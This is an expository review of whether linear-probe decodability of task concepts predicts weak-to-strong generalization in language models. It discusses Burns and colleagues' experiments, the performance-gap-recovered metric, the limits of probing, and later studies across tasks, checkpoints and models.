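# Linear salience of task concepts and weak-to-strong generalization

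## Weak supervisors, strong students and linear probes

A large pretrained model trained on the partly wrong answers of a smaller model often ends up more accurate than the smaller model, an effect called weak-to-strong generalization. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI named the effect in December 2023 in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They wrote that it might be feasible when the task is already "salient" inside the large model, and that one possible measure of salience is how well a linear probe, a very simple classifier, can recover the right answer from the model's internal activity. Together, these remarks imply a testable claim that the more easily a linear probe can read a task from the large model, the more of its potential that model should reach under weak supervision. Burns and colleagues proposed this as an intuition and did not test it across tasks, either in the 2023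 paper or in the conference version (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024). People who make this claim often also infer that weak labels draw out knowledge the large model already has and do not supply new knowledge.

### The experiment

Developers steer chatbots largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated kinds of output more likely. The method depends on people being able to tell good outputs from bad ones. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, where no human rater could reliably judge whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. To study that situation with the models they had, they used a small model in place of the human and a large model in place of the system that is more capable than its human supervisors.

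The experiment used chess puzzles, data about which chatbot replies people prefer, and 22 language datasets. Each language dataset was converted into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given answer to a science question is correct, and balanced so that guessing scores 50%. The procedure for the language tasks is as follows.

1. Split the training data in half, keeping examples that share a question or a passage on the same side. Train a small model on the correct labels of one half. This is the weak supervisor.
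2. Let the weak supervisor label the other half. Its labels are probabilities, such as 0.8 for "yes", and some of them favour the wrong answer.
3. Train a large pretrained model on those labels. This is the strong student. It never trains on a correct label, and even the decision about when to stop its training depends on agreement with the weak labels.
4. Train the same large pretrained model on correct labels instead. Its performance is the strong ceiling.

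The split matters because a model tends to do unusually well on examples it has trained on, so the supervisor's labels for those examples would make it look stronger than it is. The experimenters then give all the models the same test and score the results against the correct answers.

It is not obvious why a student would outperform its supervisor. Training pushes the student to match the supervisor, including its errors, and with unlimited data a perfect match would make the student exactly as accurate as the supervisor. The experiment may also overstate how well students would do when humans supervise models more capable than themselves. Burns and colleagues point out that a future model trained on human writing will probably be good at predicting human judgments, including mistakes, whereas their students had no comparable practice at predicting a small model's mistakes. Pretraining text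 also contains people discussing and answering questions much like the test questions. There may be no such text for abilities beyond the human level, which could make those abilities harder to bring out.

To put the tasks on a common scale, Burns and colleagues use the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%. Then PGR = (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5, so the student has recovered half of the gap. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than the supervisor, and 1 means that weak labels worked as well as correct ones. PGR is unstable when the gap is small, because the gap is its denominator. Scores of 60%, 61% and 62% also give 0.5, but a one-point error in the student's score would move PGR to 0 or 1. Comparisons of PGR across tasks therefore need to account for the size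 of the gap.

### The linear probe

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer turns its input into a long list of numbers called activations. The model's weights are the adjustable numbers that determine how each layer does this. Finetuning means continuing to train a pretrained model on a narrower task, which normally changes weights throughout the network. Freezing the weights means leaving them unchanged.

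A linear probe works on a frozen model. The experimenter runs labelled examples through it, records the activations, and fits a separate small classifier that predicts the label from them. For a yes-or-no task the usual probe is logistic regression:

p(yes) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the vector of activations, w holds one weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ converts w · h + b into a probability. Fitting the probe changes only w and b. The probe answers "yes" wherever w · h + b is positive, so the boundary between its two answers is a hyperplane (a straight line if there are only two activations). The linear decodability of a task is the accuracy on new examples of a probe trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues measured it at the model's final activations, just before the step that predicts the next word.

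Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers because probes measure a model without influencing it. For more than two classes, they used the same construction, softmax(Wh + b). In ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, the error of their probes fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they measured. The later layers cannot contain more information about the picture than the picture itself, so the error fell because the information became easier for a linear probe to use.

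### Information that no linear probe can read

In a model with only two activations, each either 0 or 1, a concept could hold when exactly one of them is 1. This relation is exclusive or (XOR).

| First activation | Second activation | Concept holds? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | no |

The two activations contain all the information needed to determine the answer, but no linear probe classifies all four points correctly. *Comparing Classical and Quantum Variational Classifiers on the XOR Problem* (2026) credits this observation to Minsky and Papert and proves it by contradiction. Let the probe have weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b. The first row requires b ≤ 0. The two middle rows require w₂ + b > 0 and w₁ + b > 0, and adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Since b ≤ 0, it follows that w₁ + w₂ + b > 0, but the last row requires w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0.

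A straight line can classify at most three of the four points correctly. Logistic regression does worse, because its best fit sets every weight to zero and outputs a probability of 0.5 for every point. If we add a third activation, the product of the first two, a linear probe can classify all four points correctly, since x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ equals 1 when the concept holds and 0 when it does not. The new activation adds no information, because it is computed from the other two. A real network can also compute new activations like this from one layer to the next, so a concept that a linear probe cannot read in an early layer may be easy to read in a later one.

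Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give this a general form. Their own example is an intercepted message in cipher: in Shannon's sense it contains the enemy's plans, but a reader who cannot break the cipher learns nothing from it. They therefore define information relative to a family V of permitted predictors:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

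H_V(Y) is the lowest average surprise (negative log-probability) that any predictor in V can achieve about Y without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest it can achieve when it sees X. In the XOR example, uncertainty about the label starts at one bit. If V contains every possible function, the activations remove all of that uncertainty, so the usable information is one bit. If V contains only logistic regressions, the best prediction is still 0.5 everywhere, so the usable information is zero. Adding the product raises the usable information to one bit. Computation can therefore create usable information, although it can never create Shannon information.

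The presence of information in a model's representations is therefore a poor guide to what the model has learned. *Conditional probing* (2021) notes that, for unrestricted predictors, two representations are equally useful if each can be converted into the other without loss. By that standard, the raw text of a question is at least as good as anything a language model computes from it. Linear decodability is a stricter test because the answer must be recoverable from a weighted sum of the model's activations.

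Salience, a looser notion, is how easily a concept can be elicited from a model's existing representations. Linear decodability is one proposed measure of it. Burns and colleagues also suggest that eliciting a salient concept should not require changing the model much, and they list how best to define "salience" as an open question. Decodability and salience could differ in at least two ways.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) points out that a hyperplane may separate two classes by an arbitrarily thin margin, in which case the network's next layer may be unable to compute even a simple "and" of that feature with another. A probe with plenty of correct labels might still find the direction, but it is less clear that training on noisy labels would.

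Weak labels fit the correct answer fairly well, but they fit what the supervisor would say even better, and the student could learn either. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) describes networks trained on data in which several features predicted the label. The networks tended to favour the feature that was most decodable before training, sometimes even over a harder feature that predicted the label better. If language models behave similarly under finetuning, the outcome should depend on how decodable the true concept is compared with the supervisor's mistakes. A probe trained on correct labels measures only the decodability of the true concept.

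### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe is a trained model, so its accuracy may come from its own training rather than from the representation. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a check for this. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained probes on a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary is assigned a random tag that a probe can predict only by memorizing words. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points.

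That result favours linear probes, but another from the same experiments complicates ranking by probe accuracy. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second on the real task (97.2% to 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 to 31.4). The order of the layers depends on which measure is used, and the order of a set of tasks might too.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still treats selectivity as a standard baseline, but the measure has problems. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when a randomized model replaced the trained one, so the control reflects the representation as well as the probe. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, notes that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences. Many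 of the language tasks in the weak-to-strong experiments involve a whole passage or a question with its answer. If each passage occurs only once, a probe trained on random labels learns nothing it can apply to the test examples. Testing on new examples already guards against memorization in such cases, but not against reliance on a superficial cue that correlates with the label, such as the length of the answer.

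A probe can score high on a concept that the network did not learn in training. Alain and Bengio probed a digit-recognition network before training and found that its random layers reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%.

A probe can recover information that doesn't help a model with its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense could not help. A small nonlinear probe still recovered tense from one such model with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a model of the same design trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of the information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors, since the probe reached only about 61% on models of the same type that started from random vectors.

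Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested more directly whether a model uses a property by deleting what the probe had found. They fitted a linear probe for the property to the activations of BERT, a language model from Google, removed the direction the probe relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could beat guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words. Removing coarse parts of speech cut its accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, whereas removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%. The beginnings of phrases were also easy to decode, at 85.1% against 59.3% for guessing the most common label, but removing them left word prediction at 94.2%. Across six properties, probe accuracy had a rank correlation of about 0.09 with the damage from removal. This is a small sample, and BERT could see the word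 it was predicting in these runs. When the word was hidden, removing phrase boundaries did lower accuracy by about one percentage point.

Other evidence is mixed. Belinkov cites Lovering and colleagues, who found that models tend to make predictions in line with the properties that are easiest to extract from them. He also cites Tamkin and colleagues, who found a mismatch between the features that probe well and those that matter when one finetunes the model. The second finding is closer to the weak-to-strong setting, where the student is finetuned. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, and then testing them by intervening on the model.

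How much these problems matter depends on what the probe is used for. Linear decodability might predict PGR across tasks even if the pretrained model never used the decoded direction. The problems are more serious for the inference that the student already knew the answer, because being able to read a direction from the activations doesn't show that the model used it. A failed linear probe is also only weak evidence that the model lacks a concept. In Burns and colleagues' averages, finetuning on correct labels reached 82% accuracy, while linear probes reached 72%.

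### Elicitation and teaching

Elicitation trains a model to use knowledge it already has, while teaching gives it knowledge it lacked. If a model can already tell favourable film reviews from hostile ones, a few labels may only show it which distinction to report. If the labels follow an arbitrary code, the model has to learn the code from them. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) makes the same distinction between surfacing latent capabilities and imparting new ones. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes making accessible behaviours more likely from widening the set of behaviours a model can reach, and warns that the training method does not determine which has occurred. For example, finetuning on good enough demonstrations can create a capability, and reinforcement learning can merely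 amplify an existing one.

PGR also doesn't distinguish eliciting knowledge the student already has from teaching it something new, since a student could recover half the gap either way. The distinction depends largely on what "already has" means. Suppose finetuning leads the two-activation model to compute the missing product and so to answer the XOR question. This is elicitation if all information present in the activations counts as knowledge, but teaching if only what a linear probe can read counts.

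## What Burns and colleagues measured

Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family, which OpenAI had pretrained on text but not turned into chat assistants. The models shared an architecture and a pretraining dataset. The largest, GPT-4, took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest, and was OpenAI's most capable released model when the paper came out in December 2023.

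The share of the gap that students recovered varied greatly with the kind of task. On the language tasks, PGR for the largest students was often above 0.5. On chess puzzles, it was close to 0 with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size. On the chatbot data, where a model predicts which of two replies a person preferred, it was usually about 0.1. Salience is one possible explanation for such differences. Burns and colleagues investigated it by prompting the models, finetuning them on unlabelled conversations, and fitting linear probes.

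### Prompting

Prompting leaves a model's weights unchanged, so a task that a model does well from a prompt alone is salient in a practical sense. Burns and colleagues tested prompting on seven language tasks: one on science questions, three on questions about a passage or situation, and three on ethical judgments. In the science prompt, they told the model that it would see a question followed by an answer, and asked it to respond with 1 if the answer was correct and 0 otherwise. Zero-shot prompts contained only the instruction and the item to judge, while 5-shot prompts also included five correctly labeled examples.

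Both kinds of prompting worked poorly at most model sizes and improved sharply at the largest. Five-shot prompting became competitive with finetuning on correct labels on many but not all of the tasks, and only for the largest models. Burns and colleagues took this to mean that knowledge relevant to these tasks is fairly easy to elicit from very large models.

Burns and colleagues then gave the five examples the weak supervisor's labels. Accuracy was lower than with correct labels, and it rose with the quality of the supervisor, as it does in finetuning. But for the largest students, five weakly labelled examples did about as well as finetuning on weak labels for half a dataset, or better. Finetuning generally did better than the five examples when it included a confidence loss, a term in the training objective that reinforces the student's confident answers even where they contradict the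 weak labels.

These results are averages over the seven tasks, so they don't show whether the tasks that are easiest to prompt also have the highest PGR. They may also overstate how well prompting works. Burns and colleagues conjecture that seeing similar questions in pretraining helps a model more when it is prompted than when it is finetuned.

The chess results across model sizes do not favour the simple version of the claim. Zero-shot accuracy on the puzzles rose with model size, so by this measure the task became more accessible. For a given supervisor, however, PGR fell as the student grew. Some students trained on labels from much weaker supervisors were less accurate than a model of the same size prompted zero-shot. Chess is an unusual case because the pretraining data included games in the same notation as the puzzles. Increasing the student's size also widens the gap to its supervisor,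 which could lower PGR regardless of how salient the task is.

### Finetuning on unlabelled conversations

In the conference version, Burns and colleagues suggest that students may have done badly on the chatbot data because base models do not naturally or saliently represent the comparison between two replies. If so, making the comparison more salient should help. Earlier work had found that a language model trained on online reviews comes to represent sentiment saliently without being told which reviews are favourable. Similarly, before the weak-to-strong step, Burns and colleagues trained the student to predict the text of the chatbot conversations and all the candidate replies, including those that people had ranked worst, without showing it the human preferences.

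The extra training raised PGR by about 0.1 to 0.2. It also improved models that then learned from correct labels, so for a fair comparison Burns and colleagues gave the ceiling model the same extra training. The gain in PGR remained. When they also stopped training at the point where accuracy on the correct labels was best, PGR reached about 0.3 to 0.4. They point out that stopping this way is a form of cheating, because it uses labels that the student is not supposed to have.

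The result fits the conjecture about salience but doesn't establish it. Burns and colleagues report no probe accuracy for this task before or after the extra training, so we don't know whether the comparison became easier to read from the activations. They could have measured this fairly easily, because their preference model already scores each reply with a linear layer on top of the network and compares the two scores. Fitting only that layer on correct preferences would have served as a probe. The student may instead have become better at handling this kind of text. And since some of the replies came from humans or stronger models, the unlabelled text may have carried some information about what a good reply looks like.

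### Probes before and after weak supervision

In the probe experiment, Burns and colleagues tested whether training on weak labels changes how easily a linear classifier can read the correct answer from a model's activations. For the language tasks, they had replaced each model's output layer with a linear classifier on the final activations, so a finetuned model's answer is also a linear readout of those activations, like a probe's. They compared five procedures, which differ in which labels, if any, they used to train the rest of the network and which labels they used to fit the classifier at the end.

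| Labels that changed the network | Labels that fitted the final classifier | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | weak | below 72% |
| none | correct | 72% |
| weak | weak | below 78% |
| weak | correct | 78% |
| correct | correct | 82% |

The paper's text gives exact figures only for the three procedures that end with correct labels. The 72% is the linear decodability of the tasks in the base model, ten points below the result of finetuning on correct labels. Burns and colleagues conclude that for most of the tasks, the base model's final activations do not represent the best solution fully linearly.

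The 78% comes from finetuning the model on weak labels, freezing it, and fitting a new probe on correct labels. The improvement over the base model, as a share of the ten-point gap, is

(78 − 72) / (82 − 72) = 6 / 10 = 60%

This resembles PGR but differs from it because both the starting point and the result are accuracies of probes trained on correct labels. The 60% is approximate because each accuracy is rounded to a whole percentage, so the true value could be anywhere between 50% and 70%.

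The increase from 72% to 78% is more surprising, because the weak labels were partly wrong and training on them still made the right answer easier to read from the student's activations. The student's own final classifier, which had learned from weak labels, did noticeably worse than the new probe on the same activations. So part of the gap between a weakly supervised student and its ceiling comes from the last layer, which weights the available features in a way that fits the supervisor's answers better than the correct ones.

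It is less clear that the weak labels caused the improvement. Finetuning on them also exposes the model to thousands of examples of the task's text, and the chatbot experiment suggests that this exposure can help even without labels. None of the five procedures separates the two effects. Finetuning a model on the same text without labels and then probing it would have separated them.

The 78% result is useful as a diagnosis, but the method behind it can't be used to supervise a model more capable than its supervisors, because the final probe needs correct labels and nobody has them. Anyone with enough correct labels could finetune on them directly and get 82%. Burns and colleagues propose first using weak labels to make the concept more linear, then finding it with a simpler method based on probes. They did not report reaching 78% with a version of the second step that uses no correct labels.

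They relate the result to research on spurious cues, which are features that accompany the right label in the training data without determining it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained image classifiers to tell waterbirds from landbirds using images in which the background nearly always predicted the type of bird. In one version, every waterbird in the training set appeared over water and every landbird over land. The resulting classifier was only 38.4% accurate on its worst combination of bird and background. With the same birds on plain grey, its accuracy on the harder type of bird was 94%, close to the 95.5% of a classifier trained on grey backgrounds. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background. Refitting that layer on a small set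 of images in which the background was uninformative largely corrected the problem.

As in the bird experiment, training with a bias can produce biased answers and good features at the same time. But the bird labels were correct, so recognising the bird was never a disadvantage in training. A weak supervisor's labels are sometimes wrong, and in those cases training penalises a student that represents the truth for following it. In this respect, Burns and colleagues found more than the bird experiment would lead one to expect.

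Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a probe could no longer recover the real feature well when the cue predicted the label perfectly and was much simpler than the real feature, as with a handwritten digit placed above a photograph of a car or truck. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined refitting the last layer on medical data, among other things, and found that it can improve accuracy on the hardest groups but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. Both the bird experiment and the 78% depend on having some trustworthy labels. The approach might be practical if a handful were enough, but Burns and colleagues do not say how many their final probe used.

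### A later report of the same effect

Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama (2024), in *Explanation, Debate, Align*, also report that linear probes did better after weak-to-strong training than before, with a larger gain for sentiment than for intent. They show this in a chart but don't give the accuracies in the text.

Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama's paper is very weak evidence of a replication. They write that they used GPT-4-family models through OpenAI's API and replaced the output layer, but the public API doesn't let customers do that or read the activations that a probe needs. Several of their main results also match the original ones closely. In both papers, the confidence loss raises median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%, and finetuning on unlabelled chatbot data adds 10 to 20%. Yet only six of the 22 language tasks they list are among the 22 in the original, and none tests intent. An independent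 experiment on mostly different tasks would be unlikely to reproduce the figures so closely. The finding that weak labels make the correct answer more decodable therefore still rests on the original experiment.

### Weak-to-strong training with frozen weights

Burns and colleagues also ran the weak-to-strong procedure by training probes instead of finetuning the supervisor, student and ceiling models. The student could only reweight features it already had from pretraining, which makes this a purer case of elicitation than finetuning.

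On eight language tasks, probes gave results qualitatively similar to those from finetuning, but with lower accuracy. Because probes are much faster to train, Burns and colleagues used them to try out ideas, and first saw promising results for the confidence loss with probes. They also used frozen-weight probes in an image experiment and in some tests with artificial label errors.

Burns and colleagues also tried fitting a probe first and then finetuning the whole network, which other researchers had proposed as a way to avoid damaging pretrained features. This did not improve on ordinary finetuning. The 78% came from the reverse order, and in this experiment they were looking for a usable weak-to-strong method, so the two results don't conflict.

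### The comparison that is missing

Testing whether linear decodability predicts weak-to-strong generalization requires checking whether tasks with higher decodability also have higher PGR. The conference version introduces its appendix as a study of how salience relates to weak-to-strong generalization, but neither version reports the correlation between decodability and PGR.

The averages cannot show whether more decodable tasks generalize better, as the claim predicts. Suppose two tasks have probe accuracies of 62% and 82%, which average 72%. The claim holds if their PGRs are 0.3 and 0.7 respectively and fails if they are 0.7 and 0.3, but the average PGR is 0.5 in both cases. Burns and colleagues also do not say which subset of the language tasks they averaged over to get the 72%, 78% and 82%, or how large the supervisor and student were.

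Burns and colleagues published some of the data needed for a test. For confidentiality, their graphs identify datasets by number instead of name, but the numbers are consistent throughout. A reader could therefore estimate probe accuracy from one set of curves and PGR from another for the eight tasks in the frozen-weight experiment. The test would be weak because, with eight tasks, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and errors in reading the curves would matter most on tasks where the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small.

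Probing only the final activations is another limitation, because a concept may be easier to read from earlier layers, as parts of speech were in ELMo. A low score at the last layer could therefore understate how accessible a task is, and the size of the error could differ between tasks.

A later study, *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), correlates probe accuracy with weak-to-strong accuracy across stages of a model's pretraining, not across tasks.

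## Whether linear decodability predicts weak-to-strong performance

Linear decodability could predict weak-to-strong performance in three comparisons. With one model and many tasks, the student should do best on the tasks that are easiest to decode, as Burns and colleagues' remarks imply. With one task and many checkpoints (copies of a model saved during pretraining), the student should improve as the task becomes easier to decode. With one task and several finished models, the model in which the task is easiest to decode should make the best student. A correlation in one comparison may not hold in the others, because different things change along with decodability. For example, almost everything about a model improves during pretraining, whereas changing the task also changes the mistakes the supervisor makes.

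### Across tasks

The closest test across tasks used correct labels. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) studied 70 relations, such as the one linking a place to its continent, in eleven language models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The study measured how well a linear probe could recover each relation's answers from the pretrained model's activations. It then replaced the answers with arbitrary words, so that "Europe" might become "crab", and finetuned the model on the new words for some places without telling it the rule. A model that has learned "crab" for Paris should also give "crab" for Munich, but only if it can use its existing knowledge that both cities are in Europe.

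The more decodable relations generalized better in every model, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 across relations. The correlations were still 0.70 to 0.82 after Mehri and Schütze controlled for how well the model recalled the original answers, the number of answers and training examples, and how often the places or other subjects occurred in pretraining text. The probe also helped predict the errors. When a finetuned model gave the wrong word, the original answer behind that word was more often among the probe's top guesses than among the pretrained model's top guesses.

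This is good evidence that decodability predicts how well a model learns a task from correct labels. In the weak-to-strong experiment, that corresponds more closely to the strong ceiling than to the student's performance. Because the labels contained no supervisor mistakes, the result doesn't show whether decodability also predicts how well a student avoids copying them.

EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, did use weak labels, with a small model, Qwen1.5 0.5B, supervising Llama 3 8B on 25 datasets, most of them from the original experiment. On four of these, the supervisor, student and ceiling were all nearly perfect, which left no gap to recover. PGR was positive on the other 21 but varied strongly between datasets, and decodability would have to explain that variation.

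EleutherAI also fitted linear probes to Llama's activations, but trained them on the weak labels to see whether they could replace or improve the finetuned student. The probes did poorly on many datasets but occasionally beat the student. These results aren't a sound basis for ranking the tasks by decodability, because a probe trained on weak labels may fail when the right answer is hard to decode or when the supervisor's mistakes are easy to decode.

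Refitting the probes on correct labels would supply the missing measure, and EleutherAI has published its code. With 21 tasks, instead of the eight in Burns and colleagues' frozen-weight experiment, a correlation of about 0.43 would be statistically significant. Probing several layers would be best, since EleutherAI got slightly better results from middle layers than from early or late layers.

### Across checkpoints

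*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* provides the main direct evidence that decodability and weak-to-strong accuracy are correlated. Its students were 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, and its supervisors were models of about one billion parameters. Both tasks involved judging which of two chatbot replies was better, based on helpfulness in the HH-RLHF dataset and harmlessness in CAI-Harmless. Each task had 4,000 examples with weak labels and another 4,000 for testing.

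The earliest checkpoints made poor students, and for Pythia, weak-to-strong generalization essentially failed at about the first 15 checkpoints. Student accuracy then rose and levelled off, and the accuracy of linear probes on the last layer followed a similar curve. The experimenters calculated how closely student accuracy was related to probe accuracy and to evaluation loss, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, over the first 50 checkpoints. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in student accuracy that a straight-line fit accounts for. Rank correlation measures only how closely the two quantities agree on the order of the checkpoints (the sign is reversed for loss, since lower is better).

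| Student and task | R², probe | R², loss | Rank correlation, probe | Rank correlation, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.49 |

The paper concludes that probes predict weak-to-strong performance substantially better than loss does. That is right for Pythia but less clear for OLMo, where loss is the better predictor by rank correlation on harmlessness and, marginally, by R² on helpfulness.

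The correlations are also weaker evidence than they look, because most abilities improve early in pretraining and any two quantities that rise together will correlate. The comparison with loss partly answers this objection, since loss improves over the same period. But nearly a third of the Pythia checkpoints used come from the stage when weak-to-strong generalization was failing, so much of the correlation may reflect the difference between barely trained models and reasonably trained ones. A more informative test would be whether probe accuracy predicts the smaller ups and downs after both curves level off, but the published correlations stop at checkpoint 50. The p-values, as low as 2 × 10⁻²⁵, assume that the checkpoints are independent observations, although neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model.

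These correlations use the student's accuracy rather than its PGR. The supervisor stayed the same while the student's pretraining advanced, so the strong ceiling presumably rose too, and the student could become more accurate without recovering a larger share of the gap.

It is also unclear how the experimenters trained the students. The main text describes a linear layer on top of a frozen network, while the appendix describes finetuning at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. That rate is more usual for finetuning a whole network, and Burns and colleagues used one a hundred times higher for their linear probes. If the network was frozen, the student and the probe are both linear classifiers on the same activations, with the student trained on weak labels and the probe on correct ones. We would then expect their accuracies to rise together. Weak labels can still mislead a linear classifier, so the result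 wouldn't be circular, but we could learn little from it about finetuned students.

Even if none of these problems matters, two similar tasks cannot show whether students do better on more decodable tasks.

### Across models

An image experiment by Burns and colleagues shows that whether linear decodability predicts weak-to-strong performance can depend on how one measures success. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the task was to classify ImageNet images. The students were linear classifiers on the frozen activations of two networks, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/8, both pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. The ceiling was also a linear classifier on these activations, but trained on correct labels, so its performance is the linear decodability of the task.

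| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/8 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor accuracy | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| Student accuracy | 60.7% | 64.2% |
| Ceiling accuracy (decodability) | 63.7% | 74.9% |
| PGR | 57.8% | 41.5% |

The task was 11.2 percentage points more decodable from the ViT. The ViT's student was more accurate and improved more on its supervisor, by 7.6 points compared with 4.1, but it recovered a smaller share of the performance gap (PGR). Decodability is used as the ceiling in the PGR formula here, so higher decodability increases the denominator, and PGR falls unless the student's gain grows at least in proportion to that denominator. In this comparison, decodability correctly predicts which student is more accurate but wrongly predicts which has the higher PGR.

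Two networks are too few to show that more decodable representations generally lead to lower PGR, especially since these two also differed in design and in how long their classifiers trained. A test of the claim should specify in advance which outcome it measures, because "the student does better" could mean that the student is more accurate, that it improves more on its supervisor, or that it comes closer to its own ceiling.

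### The same decodability with different mistakes

A student's success also depends on which mistakes its supervisor makes. Burns and colleagues tested this with activations from one of their mid-sized models on SciQ, a dataset of science questions. The student was a linear classifier that used all the activations. Its representation, and therefore the task's linear decodability, stayed the same throughout.

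In one version, the supervisors were linear classifiers that used only some of the student's input activations. The student could reproduce such a supervisor exactly by ignoring the rest, and it did little better than its supervisor. In another version, Burns and colleagues randomly flipped some of the correct labels until they were as accurate as the supervisors' labels. Students trained on these labels were substantially more accurate than the labels.

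Random mistakes do less harm because they don't form a pattern that the student can learn. If 70% of the labels are correct and the mistakes are spread evenly, then 70% of the questions whose right answer is "yes" are still labeled "yes", so with enough data the best prediction of the label is also the right answer. If the supervisor fails on a recognizable type of question, the best prediction of the label is wrong for that type.

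Burns and colleagues also combined random and systematic errors by taking a supervisor whose labels the student could reproduce and randomly flipping some of those labels. The student reached about the accuracy that the supervisor had before the flips, because it filtered out the random mistakes and kept the systematic ones.

They found the same dependence in other language datasets. They made several sets of labels with equal accuracy but different mistakes, such as errors on only the longest questions or only the shortest, and PGR varied widely between the sets. Students were especially quick to learn mistakes that depended on length.

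In the most extreme version, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every prompt that stated the supervisor's answer and asked the student what it thought. The prompt still contained the full question, but copying the supervisor became trivial. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, PGR fell from about 0.8 to 0.046.

PGR can change even when the labels stay the same. On the language tasks, stopping training when accuracy on the correct labels peaked gave a PGR about 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, because students trained for longer copied more of the supervisor's mistakes. The task's decodability in the pretrained model is the same however long the student trains, so it cannot account for this difference.

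High decodability is therefore not enough for good weak-to-strong generalization. It might still predict PGR reasonably well across ordinary tasks if supervisors' mistakes were about equally easy to copy on every task, but nobody has shown this.

### A predictor that includes the supervisor

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, propose a predictor that uses the representations of both models. In their theory, each model has fixed activations, and training fits a linear function to them with a penalty on large weights. They derive a formula for the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the ceiling's:

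gap ≈ ‖P_s (I − P_w) y‖² / n

Here y is the list of correct answers to the strong model's n training examples, and I leaves a list unchanged. P_w keeps the part of a list that the weak model can reproduce from its principal components, which in practice are the directions in which its activations vary most. So (I − P_w) y is the part of the correct answers that the weak model misses, and P_s keeps as much of that part as the strong model can reproduce from its own principal components.

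The formula therefore measures what the strong model can learn and the weak model cannot. This counts against the student because the gap measures how far the student falls short of the ceiling. When the strong model can represent something the supervisor misses, the ceiling model learns it from correct labels, but the student learns the supervisor's mistake and repeats it on new examples. The student may also memorize mistakes that its principal components cannot represent, but these have almost no effect on new examples.

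Xue and colleagues illustrate this with a simple case. The correct answer y and a noise term z are unrelated random numbers, each with variance 1. The strong model has an activation exactly equal to y, while the weak model has only a noisy version, √0.6 · y + √0.4 · z. The weak model's best prediction of y is about 0.6y + 0.49z, which has an average squared error of 0.4² + 0.49² ≈ 0.4. The strong model has no principal component corresponding to z, so when trained on the weak model's predictions it learns only the 0.6y, and its error is 0.4² = 0.16.

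In this example, the answer is perfectly decodable from the strong model, and the strong ceiling has almost no error, but the student recovers only (0.4 − 0.16) / 0.4 = 60% of the gap. This equals the signal's share of the weak model's noisy activation. If that share is 90% instead, PGR is 0.9, even though the student's representation is the same.

To predict performance without knowing the correct answers, Xue and colleagues drop y and use ‖P_s (I − P_w)‖, which is the worst case over all possible lists of answers. They tested this in three settings, each with a single strong model and many weak ones:

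- 150 small networks supervised a larger one that predicted properties of molecules, on three datasets.
- 22 models that convert text into vectors supervised a stronger model of the same kind on two datasets of moral judgments.
- 28 small language models supervised Qwen-7B on science questions, product reviews and reading comprehension. In this setting, they finetuned the whole student.

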